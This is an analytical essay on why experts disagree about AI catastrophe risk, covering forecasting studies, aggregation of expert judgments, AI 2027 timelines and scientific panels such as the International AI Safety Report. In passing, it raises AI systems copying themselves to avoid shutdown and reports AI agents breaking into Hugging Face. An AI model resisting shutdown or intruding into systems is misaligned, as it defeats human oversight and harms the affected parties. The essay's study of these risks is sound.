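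- A panel of 272 experts convened by MIT researchers judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). The panel counted anything that killed more than a million people as a catastrophe, but also losses of more than $100 billion or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

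A newspaper could summarise all three as "experts see a 10% chance of catastrophe", but someone can accept that AI might cause $100 billion in losses by 2030 without accepting any claim about extinction.

Repetition can also make the number look better supported than it is. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) posed AI Impacts' question to 241 language models from 33 developers. He warns that their answers probably reflect published polls and developers' training choices, so they are not independent evidence. People who have seen the polls may be repeating them too.

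Experts who agree on a definition can still make very different forecasts. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that AI causes extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the risk between 60% and 80%. Others thought it was low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group declined to give an estimate because too little is known.

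### Two months of argument, and almost no movement

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why such disagreements last. It brought together 11 people who were sceptical of existential risk from AI, mainly superforecasters, and 11 experts in relevant fields who were worried about it. They had to read background material, argue with one another and look for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. The institute published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

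Over two months, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's median was still more than 150 times the sceptics'.

Participants could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason. They also didn't disagree mainly about the next few years. One of the most useful near-term questions they found was whether evaluators would discover by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute measured a question's usefulness by asking participants how likely each answer was and how much it would change their estimates. The best questions were expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of 20.

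The sceptics generally thought that the world changes slowly and that an extraordinary claim, such as a forecast of human extinction, needs very strong evidence. The groups also disagreed about how soon AI would far exceed human abilities, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill every human, and how well society would respond. A single event by 2030 is unlikely to settle all of these questions.

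The two groups were much closer on the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the worried group 40%, to a broader set of outcomes over the next thousand years, which included a major fall in population or very low well-being. Both groups could perhaps sign a statement that AI may eventually do humanity severe harm. Adding "this century" would probably lose the sceptics, but that is the part that matters most to a government deciding what to do this year.

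The institute recruited people because they disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap between them is little evidence of how much experts in general disagree. The more useful finding is that the gap changed little. The peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), accordingly describes the study as exploring the limits of this kind of collaboration. The study had only 22 participants and used arguments from early 2023, so it can't show that nobody would change their mind today.

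### Do sceptics know the arguments?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) looked for causes of disagreement in what experts already knew. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of opinion. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, while the other saw it as an agent that might escape control and thought AI safety was more important. Still, 78% of all respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

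Many respondents did not know the standard concepts of AI safety. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, a key premise of Bostrom's argument for catastrophic risk. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such concepts. Field concludes that people who want to communicate about AI safety should start by explaining its basic ideas.

This would be good news for joint advocacy, because better explanations could then reduce the disagreement. But the survey can't show whether familiarity with safety concepts leads to concern or follows from it. People who are already worried about AI have a reason to read safety papers, and will learn the vocabulary from them. People can also know a concept without accepting it, as Gallow's critique of instrumental convergence shows. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study heard the arguments for two months and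 hardly changed their forecasts. Ignorance may explain why some computer scientists have never thought about extinction, but probably not why informed people give it such different odds.

### Should governments use these probabilities?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think policymakers should not rely on estimates of the probability of existential risk from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to someone who doubts it.

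1. The forecaster could count similar past events, as a car insurer does. But there are no past events similar enough to human extinction caused by AI.
2. The forecaster could derive the number from a well-tested theory, as astronomers can use physics to estimate the risk from asteroids. There is no such theory of how AI will develop or how people will respond.
3. The forecaster could rely on personal judgement. A good record on other questions may earn some trust, but it does not show skill at predicting something unprecedented.

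A track record does little to show whose forecasts of rare events are more accurate. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 independent disasters a 0.1% chance of happening and another gives each a 1% chance. The chance that none happens is 90% if the first forecaster is right and 37% if the second is. So if none happens, the evidence favours the first forecaster by only about 2.5 to 1, even though their estimates differ tenfold.

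In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute checked the short-term predictions from a tournament it had run in 2022. AI experts in that tournament had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters had put it at 0.38%. Participants who had predicted the near future more accurately were not consistently more or less worried about extinction, so a government can't settle the dispute by trusting the forecasters with the best record so far.

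Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that, to be legitimate, a democratic state's restrictions on people should rest on reasons citizens can examine, and that "an expert feels that the risk is 10%" is not such a reason. They would rather governments choose policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

Perhaps the best reply is that governments can't avoid judging how likely a danger is. A government that does nothing about the risk of human extinction from AI acts as if that risk were small, or as if nothing could reduce it. If nobody can justify an estimate of 20%, the same objection applies to anyone who cites 0.12% as a reason for inaction.

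Even the low figure may be large enough to matter. Charles Jones uses a value of $10 million per life, at which removing a 0.12% risk of death would be worth $12,000 per person. This assumes that the risk falls on people alive today and that a policy could eliminate it, which no proposed policy is likely to do.

Forecasters can also reply that vague words are worse than unreliable numbers, because numbers at least reveal disagreement, even if they don't resolve it. Two people can both sign a statement about a "serious risk" when one means 0.1% and the other 20%, and neither may notice until someone drafts a law.

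Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case against using a single probability in a cost-benefit analysis as if someone had measured it. Their case against reporting a range of expert opinion is weaker, because a range can be enough to choose some policies. In the earlier invented example comparing acting with waiting, requiring reports first was better than doing nothing for any probability above about 0.8%. A group whose estimates ran from 1% to 20% could support that requirement without agreeing on a number, but the group would still be divided if its lowest estimate were 0.12%.

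### What is the average of 0.1% and 20%?

Suppose an association of AI researchers wants to publish a single estimate of extinction risk. Half its members say 0.1% and half say 20%, much like the two groups in the institute's study.

The arithmetic mean is

(0.1% + 20%) / 2 = 10.05%.

The association could instead average the odds. A probability of 0.1% means odds of about 0.001 (1 to 999), and 20% means odds of 0.25 (1 to 4). The geometric mean of these odds is

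√(0.001 × 0.25) ≈ 0.0158,

which corresponds to a probability of about 1.6%.

The arithmetic mean makes sense if one half of the group is right and nobody knows which. The geometric mean gives about the same importance to a change from 0.1% to 1% as to one from 1% to 10%, which suits people who judge evidence by how many times more likely it makes something. But it gives enormous weight to estimates very close to zero. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists an estimate of 0% from the computer scientist Yann LeCun. If he joined the association, the geometric mean would be zero whatever everyone else thought.

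The median is no better here. If the association had 101 members, one person would decide whether it was 0.1% or 20%.

With Jones's value of a life, removing the arithmetic mean risk of 10.05% would be worth about $1 million per person, while removing the geometric mean risk of 1.6% would be worth about $160,000. In the earlier example, mandatory outside testing was worth introducing immediately if the danger was more than 7.9% likely. A group would therefore support the rule if it used the arithmetic mean but not if it used the geometric mean, even with the same forecasts from its members.

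Neither average matches any member's view. Half the members think 10% is a hundred times too high, and the other half think it is half the true figure. The association would do better to publish the two groups' estimates separately, or to report how many members' estimates exceed a certain level. In AI Impacts' survey, for example, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of the worst outcomes, and 26% gave at least 25%. The mean was about 18% and the median was 10%, so even in a real survey, reporting the mean instead of the median nearly doubles the headline number. The response rate was only 10%, so a statement based on that survey should say "respondents" and not "AI researchers".

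### A date that slipped

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI begins to automate its own development in 2027. In one of its endings, AI kills everyone by mid-2030. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. They knew a detailed story was less likely to come true than a vague one, but thought it was useful to work through specific hypotheses.

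Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 by the time the scenario appeared. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that 2027 was still his mode, the single most likely year, and that it would be annoying to change. The mode and the median can be years apart. If a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 5% to each of the next eleven years, the mode is 2027 but the median is 2030. This forecaster also thinks there is an 80% chance that the predicted event won't happen in 2027, which readers would be unlikely to guess from a scenario with that year in its title.

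The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released in December 2025, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. The Irish Examiner reported in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* that Kokotajlo and his co-authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s rather than in 2027.

The group replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that major news outlets had compared an old mode with a new median, which exaggerated the change. The complaint was fair. Kokotajlo's own median for an automated coder was then late 2029, and Lifland's was closer to the early 2030s. But a correction about modes and medians was bound to reach fewer people than the headline.

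Critics have used slow progress against everyone who warns about AI. In August 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" because they depended on a rapid take-off that had not happened. Few forecasters had expected one by then, and the date in *AI 2027* had not yet arrived. Many people who worry about AI risk had never predicted a rapid take-off. Joint advocacy makes this problem worse, because the more a field presents itself as one group, the easier it is to blame all its members for one member's forecast.

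The AI Futures Project once again expects crucial milestones in 2027. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives next year, the headlines about a delay will look foolish; otherwise, critics could say that the group wrongly predicted 2027 twice.

### A forecast overtaken in weeks

Cautious forecasts can also be wrong. On 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute began asking its panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. METR measures task length by the time a skilled person would need, and the best result then was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours.

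On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its data, with a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. In 18 days, AI had passed the public's forecast for the whole year and nearly reached the experts' forecast.

The median expert also expected AI to reach eight hours by 2030. Getting from 3.1 to 8 hours takes about 1.4 doublings, so if the length doubled every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated in April, AI would reach eight hours before the end of 2026. That date may be too early because the calculation starts from an unusually strong model, but progress would have to slow a great deal for the experts' date to be about right. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers an earlier survey of the same panel, the institute itself says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially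 underestimating progress.

None of this shows that AGI will arrive before 2050, since a system can be very good at software tasks without being able to do every professional's job. But a joint statement that had used the panel's numbers to reassure governments would have looked out of date within weeks, and its signatories would then have found it harder to persuade anyone of their other cautious judgements.

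Events may affect the field's standing more than forecasts do. According to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr published in Greek in September 2026, people who predicted disaster seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years. Public attention returned to them after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and companies disclosed similar incidents, although the incidents did not show that anyone's estimate of the probability of extinction was correct.

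### Planning without an agreed date

Researchers who expect AGI at different dates tend to want different policies. Lifland and colleagues respond to their forecast by calling for a pause in frontier development, or at least a substantial slowdown. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 may reasonably prefer to spend the next decade setting up regulators and training their staff. A joint statement that gives a date will usually lose the support of one of these groups.

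Mowshowitz, who takes 2027 seriously, argues that a plan is bad if it assumes there is more time than that, or if it fails when nothing decisive happens in 2027. One way to meet both demands is to tie measures to events instead of dates. Researchers could agree now that governments should require stronger safeguards once independent testers find a particular capability, whether that happens next year or in 2045. Narayanan and Kapoor have since found some common ground with members of the *AI 2027* team, though the two sides still expect very different futures.

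Agreeing on the event may be difficult too. In the institute's study, even a finding that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown was expected to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates only slightly. The groups would therefore have to agree in advance on what governments should do after such a finding, and keep to that agreement even if they still disagreed about how close the finding brings humanity to disaster.

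## Can researchers agree on a policy without agreeing on the reasons?

Judges often agree on how to decide a case without agreeing on the theory behind the decision. One judge may fine a factory for polluting a river because its owners wronged the people downstream, and another because fines discourage pollution. Cass Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, argued that people in legal disputes try to settle on an outcome and a fairly narrow explanation for it, with no more theory than the case needs. If they can't agree on an abstract principle, they move to something more specific.

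Sunstein's method helps most when people have to choose something, or when they all think that doing nothing would be worse than the measure in front of them. A judge has to decide the case, but a researcher who dislikes a draft bill can decline to sign. The method is therefore compatible with the earlier observation that researchers find a bill harder to support than a general statement of concern.

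### Applying the idea to AI

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed using such agreements in AI policy. They were writing about researchers who focus on near-term problems, such as biased algorithms, and researchers who focus on long-term ones, such as catastrophic risks from far more capable systems. This is roughly the split between AI ethics and AI safety. They suggest that the two groups set a theoretical disagreement aside under two conditions:

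1. The disagreement looks intractable, either because nothing is likely to settle it soon or because people don't have time to argue it through.
2. The groups share practical problems that need urgent action.

The dispute over extinction risk seems to meet the first condition, since two months of argument in the Forecasting Research Institute's study barely moved either side's estimates. Urgency is more contentious, because someone who expects advanced AI in 2050 may see no hurry. Stix and Maas acknowledge that their proposal takes a position on this.

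Stix and Maas list several policies that researchers could support for different reasons. One is regulation of AI tools that covertly shape what people see and do. Some researchers would support it because they are concerned about surveillance and manipulation by companies and governments today. Others worry about "value lock-in", in which one generation uses technology to make its own values permanent. Both groups could support the same privacy and transparency rules. Stix and Maas also suggest policies against AI-enabled disinformation, regulation of military AI, and norms for publishing research that others could misuse.

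They assume that researchers influence policy much more when united than when split into many subgroups, and offer some historical support. Biologists and lawyers met at Asilomar in 1975 to set shared standards for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Scholars have credited the meeting's openness with informing public and political debate. Technical and social scientists who opposed anti-missile defences agreed on concrete goals, built links with American officials and Soviet scientists, and helped prepare the way for the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In nanotechnology, by contrast, a public quarrel between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley in 2003 left an oversimplified picture of a divided field.

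Three selected cases can't show that unity caused the successes. The missile scientists had access to senior officials, and both governments also had to want a treaty. Stix and Maas mention in passing that earlier efforts to put atomic weapons under international control had failed.

An incompletely theorised agreement can also break when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out what it depends on. Suppose two researchers want a company to keep an image model off the internet. One fears sexual images of real people, and the other fears a precedent for releasing more dangerous models. If engineers find a reliable way to block the sexual images, which both researchers should welcome, the first no longer has a reason to support the restriction and the coalition breaks up.

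Stix and Maas warn that two groups that settle quickly on one policy may miss another that both would have preferred after more discussion. They describe agreeing on a policy without agreeing on the reasons as a stopgap.

Their most serious warning is about vague wording. If the groups agree only that developers should act responsibly, they have agreed on an abstraction, the opposite of what Sunstein described. No policy follows from it, and appearing to agree discourages them from discussing their conflict. Stix and Maas recommend agreeing on something concrete, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. Trying to do so may reveal that the groups never agreed, for instance if safety and ethics researchers both want audits but need different records from them. The groups would do better to discover this while drafting a joint position than after a legislature has adopted it.

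### Common ground between opposed forecasts

The main documented case involves two opposed accounts published in April 2025, *AI 2027* and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI would change the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did, because people and organisations take time to adopt new technology.

That July, members of both teams attended a two-day workshop, where they looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, then wrote a first draft of what they agreed on, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) lists eleven points of agreement.

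Part of the agreement is conditional. Both teams accept that AI will be a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI", which could do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. They also accept that if someone builds and deploys it within the next decade, things will not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their framework would then have failed or stopped being useful. Much of the remaining dispute is about how likely such a deployment is.

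Several of the other points also leave room for disagreement. One concerns alignment, the problem of training AI systems to behave in line with people's values and expectations.

| What both teams accept | What the *AI 2027* authors think | What Narayanan and Kapoor think |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is unsolved, so nobody should rely on it as the only defence | It is extremely important for strong AGI, because they expect other controls to fail | It is helpful, but other controls will help manage AI's effects |
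| Current AI systems should not control critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, on their own | People could perhaps hand over important decisions later, after rigorous proof that it is safe | People will still have to control AI systems and decide how to use them |
| Rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous | Automating AI research would cause very rapid improvement | Bottlenecks, such as a lack of real-world data, would limit it |
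| AI may match experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | Some benchmarks are important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research | High scores don't mean that the underlying work will be easy to automate |

The two teams also agree that governments should require frontier developers to disclose their safety measures and publish detailed reports on why they believe their systems are safe. Both want independent auditors to evaluate the systems during training and at the end of it. They also want stronger whistleblower protections, safe harbours for independent researchers and more technical expertise in government. They even agree that it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy.

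The two teams did not have to compromise on dates to agree on disclosure. Narayanan and Kapoor explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why it is hard to find a middle ground between the two accounts, and a policy based on the average of their forecasts would suit neither team. Disclosure suits both because it would give early warning if companies were secretly speeding up AI research and would still be useful if they were not. It would also place little burden on companies, and rules like that can attract people who disagree widely about the size of the danger.

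The text in Asterisk proposes none of the more expensive measures, such as licences, limits on training or a pause, and it doesn't specify what should happen to a developer that fails an audit. The teams also still disagree about how to treat distant dangers. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including that control without alignment is enough and that governments can give "speculative" risks a low priority. The teams would face these disagreements again as soon as someone had to set a budget.

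Agreement on one of the shared forecasts has already weakened. In November 2025, everyone involved expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. The *AI 2027* authors agreed "only barely", since Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2030, Thomas Larsen's was 2033 and Eli Lifland's was 2035. A year later, Lifland and his colleagues had moved their forecasts for a similar milestone so much earlier that Lifland would probably find it hard to agree to the 2029 forecast again. Agreement on audits and disclosure has lasted better because those points don't depend on a date.

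The authors are mostly computer scientists and forecasters. Their text shows that people can agree on policies despite very different forecasts, but it doesn't show that lawyers, economists and philosophers would accept the same list.

### When majorities contradict themselves

A large group can't keep rewriting a text until everyone is satisfied, so it may prefer to vote. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, show that voting can produce a contradiction even if every voter is consistent. They start from a problem that legal scholars had noticed in courts with several judges, but that can affect any group that has to justify its decisions. One of their examples is a learned academy that wants a voice in politics.

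Suppose three experts have to decide whether to recommend licensing AI developers. They agree to support it only if AI could cause a catastrophe and licensing would reduce that risk.

| | P: AI could cause a catastrophe | Q: licensing would reduce the risk | Recommend licensing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert B | Yes | No | No |
| Expert C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

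A majority accepts P and a majority accepts Q, yet a majority rejects licensing, which depends on both. List and Pettit call this a discursive dilemma. It can arise from ordinary patterns of opinion. If 70% of a large group accept P, 70% accept Q, and the two opinions are unrelated, only 49% accept both.

One solution is to vote on P and Q and base the recommendation on the results. The group then recommends licensing and can give a clear argument for it, but two of its three members think the recommendation is wrong. Those two also have a reason to misreport their views. If Expert B pretends to doubt P, P loses its majority and the group no longer recommends licensing. The group would then deny that AI could cause a catastrophe, although two of its members believe it could.

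The other option is to vote only on licensing. The group then rejects it, as most members want, but has trouble explaining why. If it publishes its majority views on P and Q, it provides an argument for the policy it has just rejected. If it leaves them out, governments learn that the experts oppose licensing, but not whether they doubt the danger or the remedy. A government that knew the experts doubted the remedy could look for a better one.

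A cleverer voting rule won't solve the problem in general. List and Pettit prove that no rule can meet all of these demands:

- It works for every possible combination of consistent individual opinions.
- It gives every member equal weight.
- It treats all claims alike, so that the group's view of a claim depends only on what the members think of that claim.
- It produces group opinions that are complete and consistent and include everything that follows from them.

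Groups therefore have to give something up. If members vote on P and Q first, they no longer treat all claims alike, and they have to agree on which claims come first. If a chair decides, the group avoids contradictions, but governments hear the chair's opinion rather than the group's.

Requiring a larger majority also works, but may leave the group with little to say. With three linked questions, as here, the group can't contradict itself if it accepts only claims that more than two-thirds of its members support. In a group of three, that means all three must agree, so these experts would take no position on P, Q or licensing.

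Researchers could also talk until their opinions are better aligned. Majority voting stays consistent if an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, for every claim, everyone who accepts it is on one side and everyone who rejects it is on the other. AI researchers would line up this way if those most worried about AI also had the most faith in licensing. But a computer scientist may fear a catastrophe and think licensing is useless, while a lawyer may trust licensing and doubt the danger.

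The dilemma can also arise when any one of several reasons would be enough to support a policy, which helps explain why incompletely theorised agreements work. Suppose each expert would support mandatory audits if AI could cause a catastrophe or if it discriminated against job applicants. Expert D believes only the claim about catastrophe, Expert E only the claim about discrimination, and Expert F neither. Two of the three support audits, even though a majority rejects each reason for them. If the group voted on the reasons first, it would reject a policy that most members want. It can avoid this by voting on audits directly and letting members give their own reasons.

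### Can researchers share too much?

Agreement may not always help researchers find the truth. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated groups of researchers on a computer and found that a group is sometimes more reliable when its members know less about one another's results.

*What is the Zollman effect?* (2020) quotes an explanation by Jonathan Weisberg, who imagines doctors testing a new treatment. The model makes several assumptions:

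- The doctors know how well the old treatment works, but not whether the new one is better.
- Each doctor uses whichever treatment currently looks better.
- Only doctors who use the new treatment produce evidence about it.
- They report their results honestly to the colleagues they are connected to, and everyone updates rationally on what they hear.

Suppose a new medical treatment is slightly better than the old one, but early trials go badly by chance. If every doctor hears about the results, they may all return to the old treatment, and nobody will collect the data that would correct the mistake. If fewer doctors hear about them, some will probably keep using the new treatment long enough to show that it is better.

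A calculation much simpler than Zollman's model shows why independence can help. Suppose a new treatment cures 60% of patients and the old one 50%, and a doctor tries the new one on ten people. There is a 17% chance that four or fewer recover, which makes the new treatment look worse. If five doctors rely on that trial, there is the same 17% chance that they all abandon the better treatment. If each runs a separate trial and ignores the others, the chance that all five abandon it is about 1 in 8,000. But there is also a 60% chance that at least one of them is misled, and that doctor would benefit from hearing the others' results.

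Later work limits how far the result can guide real communities. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* by Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2015) shows that the advantage of fewer connections depends on the model's settings and appears mainly when the problem is hard, for example because the treatments are almost equally good and a few researchers run small trials. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) himself writes that more connections are not unequivocally good or bad, because their effect depends on the learning problem and on other features of the community.

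Zollman also describes information cascades, which are closer to what can happen with open letters and expert polls. Suppose people take turns drawing three marbles each from a bag and guessing aloud whether it contains more red or more blue. They hear the earlier guesses but can't see the marbles others drew. If the first three people say red, a fourth who has drawn two blue marbles and one red should also say red. The first person must have drawn at least two reds, which at least cancels out the fourth person's draw, and the other two guesses make red slightly more likely. Everyone after that will say red for much the same reason, so their guesses add almost no information, and the whole group can be wrong without anyone having reasoned badly.

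Laboratory experiments have largely confirmed this for groups as a whole, although some participants help the others by relying on the marbles they drew themselves. The players would do better if they could show one another their marbles. AI researchers can do something similar by writing down their estimates before they see anyone else's, and by publishing the evidence behind them. An estimate made this way is better evidence of what a researcher would have concluded alone than a signature added below a hundred famous names.

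Zollman's original model concerns options that people can learn about only by trying them, which is partly true of laws. If every government gave up on licensing because the first scheme went badly, nobody would find out whether a better one could work. Safety research could have the same problem if a joint list of priorities drew all the funding to a few methods. The model is a weaker argument against signing a joint statement, because a researcher can publicly support a reporting duty and still work on a hypothesis that the other signatories reject.

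Separation between fields may have benefits too. *Testimonial Norms* models scientists who sometimes misunderstand one another. In the model, communities whose members communicate mostly with experts in their own fields make discoveries faster but spread them less accurately. If AI research works like this, the gap between safety and ethics researchers may harm their research less than it harms the advice governments receive.

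The main reply to Zollman is that policy can't wait for the long run. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* itself reports a robust trade-off between a community's reliability and how quickly it reaches a correct conclusion. Suppose a closely connected group has a 90% chance of reaching the right answer after one year, and a loosely connected group has a 95% chance after three. If there is a 30% chance each year that the harm comes first, the close group has a 63% chance of being right in time (0.9 × 0.7), compared with 33% for the loose group (0.95 × 0.7³). If the yearly chance of harm is only 1%, the loose group does better, at 92% compared with 89%. The two are equal at a yearly chance of about 2.7%. People who disagree about when dangerous AI might arrive therefore have reason to disagree about how much time to allow for dissent.

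Governments can avoid part of this trade-off by acting on the early answer while funding research by people who think it is wrong. This is easier with a reporting duty, which a legislature can repeal, than with the release of a powerful open-weight model, which nobody can take back.

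## What can scientific panels agree on, and how do they do it?

A government that wants to act on researchers' early answer may hear different answers depending on whom it asks. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, for example, would give very different replies about the risk of human extinction from AI. Scientific panels assess the research together to try to give governments an answer that depends less on whom they ask.

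The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988. People often compare the UN's new AI panel with the IPCC, according to United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025).

### How the climate panel reaches agreement

Rishi Bommasani describes most of the IPCC's procedure in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*. Oweke, in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, adds the part that governments play. In outline, it runs like this:

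1. Governments help define the questions that the next report will examine.
2. Governments and organisations nominate experts, sending in each person's CV, publications and field.
3. A bureau of experts chooses the authors. It looks for expertise on the topic and for a balance of regions, genders, institutions and disciplines.
4. The authors join one of three working groups. One covers the physical science of climate change, another its impacts and how people can adapt, and the last how to limit it.
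5. Each group meets repeatedly and argues until its members reach a reasoned agreement. They don't vote.
6. Outside reviewers and governments comment on successive drafts.
7. Governments go through the summary for policymakers line by line and propose changes. The scientists can veto any change that misstates the science.

The panel's authors express uncertainty in words with fixed meanings. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" means at least 90%. If they can't agree, they can describe the competing interpretations. Bommasani reports that dissenting comments stay attached to the text.

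Line-by-line approval makes it hard for a government to dispute a sentence later, though it slows everything down and seems to invite political interference. Diplomats are not supposed to reopen the summary during UN climate negotiations, which gives it what Bommasani, quoting earlier research, calls a "perceived binding force". The IPCC also calls its work policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive. Its authors can tell governments how much warming to expect from a given path of emissions, but not which path to choose.

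A full assessment takes six to seven years, and Oweke adds that governments have found it harder to approve the text as climate change has become more political. An AI report that took six years and came out about now would have begun before ChatGPT existed.

### What consensus can leave out

In 2007, Oppenheimer and colleagues criticised the climate panel's results. As Bommasani summarises their argument, a panel seeking consensus tends to concentrate on expected outcomes with numerical estimates, because its members can agree on those. It may then give more extreme possibilities too little attention, or none. Policymakers need to know about these possibilities too, since a small chance of an enormous loss can matter more than the expected case.

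The problem is probably worse for AI, because experts disagree most about the extreme risks. A panel might be split evenly between estimates of 0.1% and 20%, like the association in the earlier example. If it published only what no member thought too alarming, it would publish 0.1%, which half its members would think is 200 times too low.

The IPCC's vocabulary would not help much in describing the chance of catastrophe. On its scale, a 0.1% chance is "exceptionally unlikely" (at most 1%) and a 20% chance is "unlikely" (at most 33%). A minister could find either term reassuring, even though a 20% chance of catastrophe is alarming.

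### The *International AI Safety Report*

The *International AI Safety Report* follows some of this procedure but gives governments much less power. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, worked on the 2026 edition with two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, and a writing team of over 30 people. Subject experts reviewed early drafts. A panel of government nominees, a group of senior advisers, and reviewers from industry and civil society then commented on a combined draft. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers decided which comments to accept.

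Bengio, Clare and colleagues list nominees from 29 countries, including China, and from the EU, the OECD and the UN. The United States has no nominee, which matters because its government has the most influence over frontier developers. But its absence matters less than it would at the IPCC, because no government has to approve the text and many of the writers work at American universities and institutes.

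The team also uses sources that have not been peer reviewed. *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the published rules for the first edition, explains that the field moves too fast to rely on peer-reviewed research alone, though writers must cite only high-quality sources. Bommasani says the writers judge quality by a source's originality, its impact, and how openly it discusses its methods, limitations and opposing views. Public health has a more formal system, called GRADE, for scoring the strength of evidence. The AI report depends more on its writers' judgement, but excluding preprints and company documents would leave out much of what researchers know about the newest models.

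The same rules explain what should happen when people disagree:

- The report should say where experts agree, and where and why they don't.
- The chair and the secretariat try to bring the government nominees to a consensus.
- If they fail, the chair decides.
- Nominees who still object can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

Letting the chair decide avoids deadlock and the contradictions that List and Pettit found in majority voting. But governments may then be reading the chair's judgement on the points where experts are most divided. The choice of contributors reduces this danger a little. The senior advisers in 2026 included Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, whose views on extinction risk are far apart, and both had a chance to object to the draft. The economist Daron Acemoglu was also a senior adviser, and the Institute for Law & AI was among the reviewers, but most of the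 writing team specialises in AI or AI policy.

What could they all live with? The 2026 edition's findings on particular risks usually combine something firm with something open:

| Subject | What the writers state firmly | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-associated groups use AI in their operations | Whether attackers or defenders will benefit more |
| Biological and chemical weapons | AI can provide expert-level laboratory instructions | How far the difficulty of obtaining materials still holds attackers back |
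| AI-generated content | People use it for scams, blackmail and sexual images made without consent | How common and how severe these harms are |
| Jobs | AI will probably automate many tasks in knowledge work | Whether new jobs will make up for the lost ones |
| Loss of control | The systems of 2025 lacked the abilities it would require | Whether tests would reveal those abilities in later systems |

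Panels make firm statements mostly about things that have already happened or that researchers can demonstrate in a laboratory. They leave open how large a harm is or in which direction it will change, and governments often need those answers before they set a budget. On jobs, for instance, Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that early evidence shows no effect on overall employment but some decline in demand for junior workers in exposed occupations such as writing. Economists can accept that statement whether or not they expect mass unemployment.

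The 2026 edition deals with extreme outcomes partly by describing scenarios. The OECD developed four for 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute supplied forecasts. A writer who thinks a dramatic acceleration is very unlikely can accept a chapter that describes it as one possibility. Using scenarios keeps extreme outcomes in the report, which partly answers Oppenheimer and colleagues' criticism. But a government can't use a scenario without a probability to decide how much to spend on preparing for it.

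The firm findings can also go out of date. The current edition covers evidence published before December 2025, and reports that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. METR's result for Claude Mythos surpassed that in May. Readers will also want to know whether the next edition repeats the statement about loss of control, now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face. Shorter updates between editions help somewhat. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025), for example, covered technical safeguards and risk management in November 2025.

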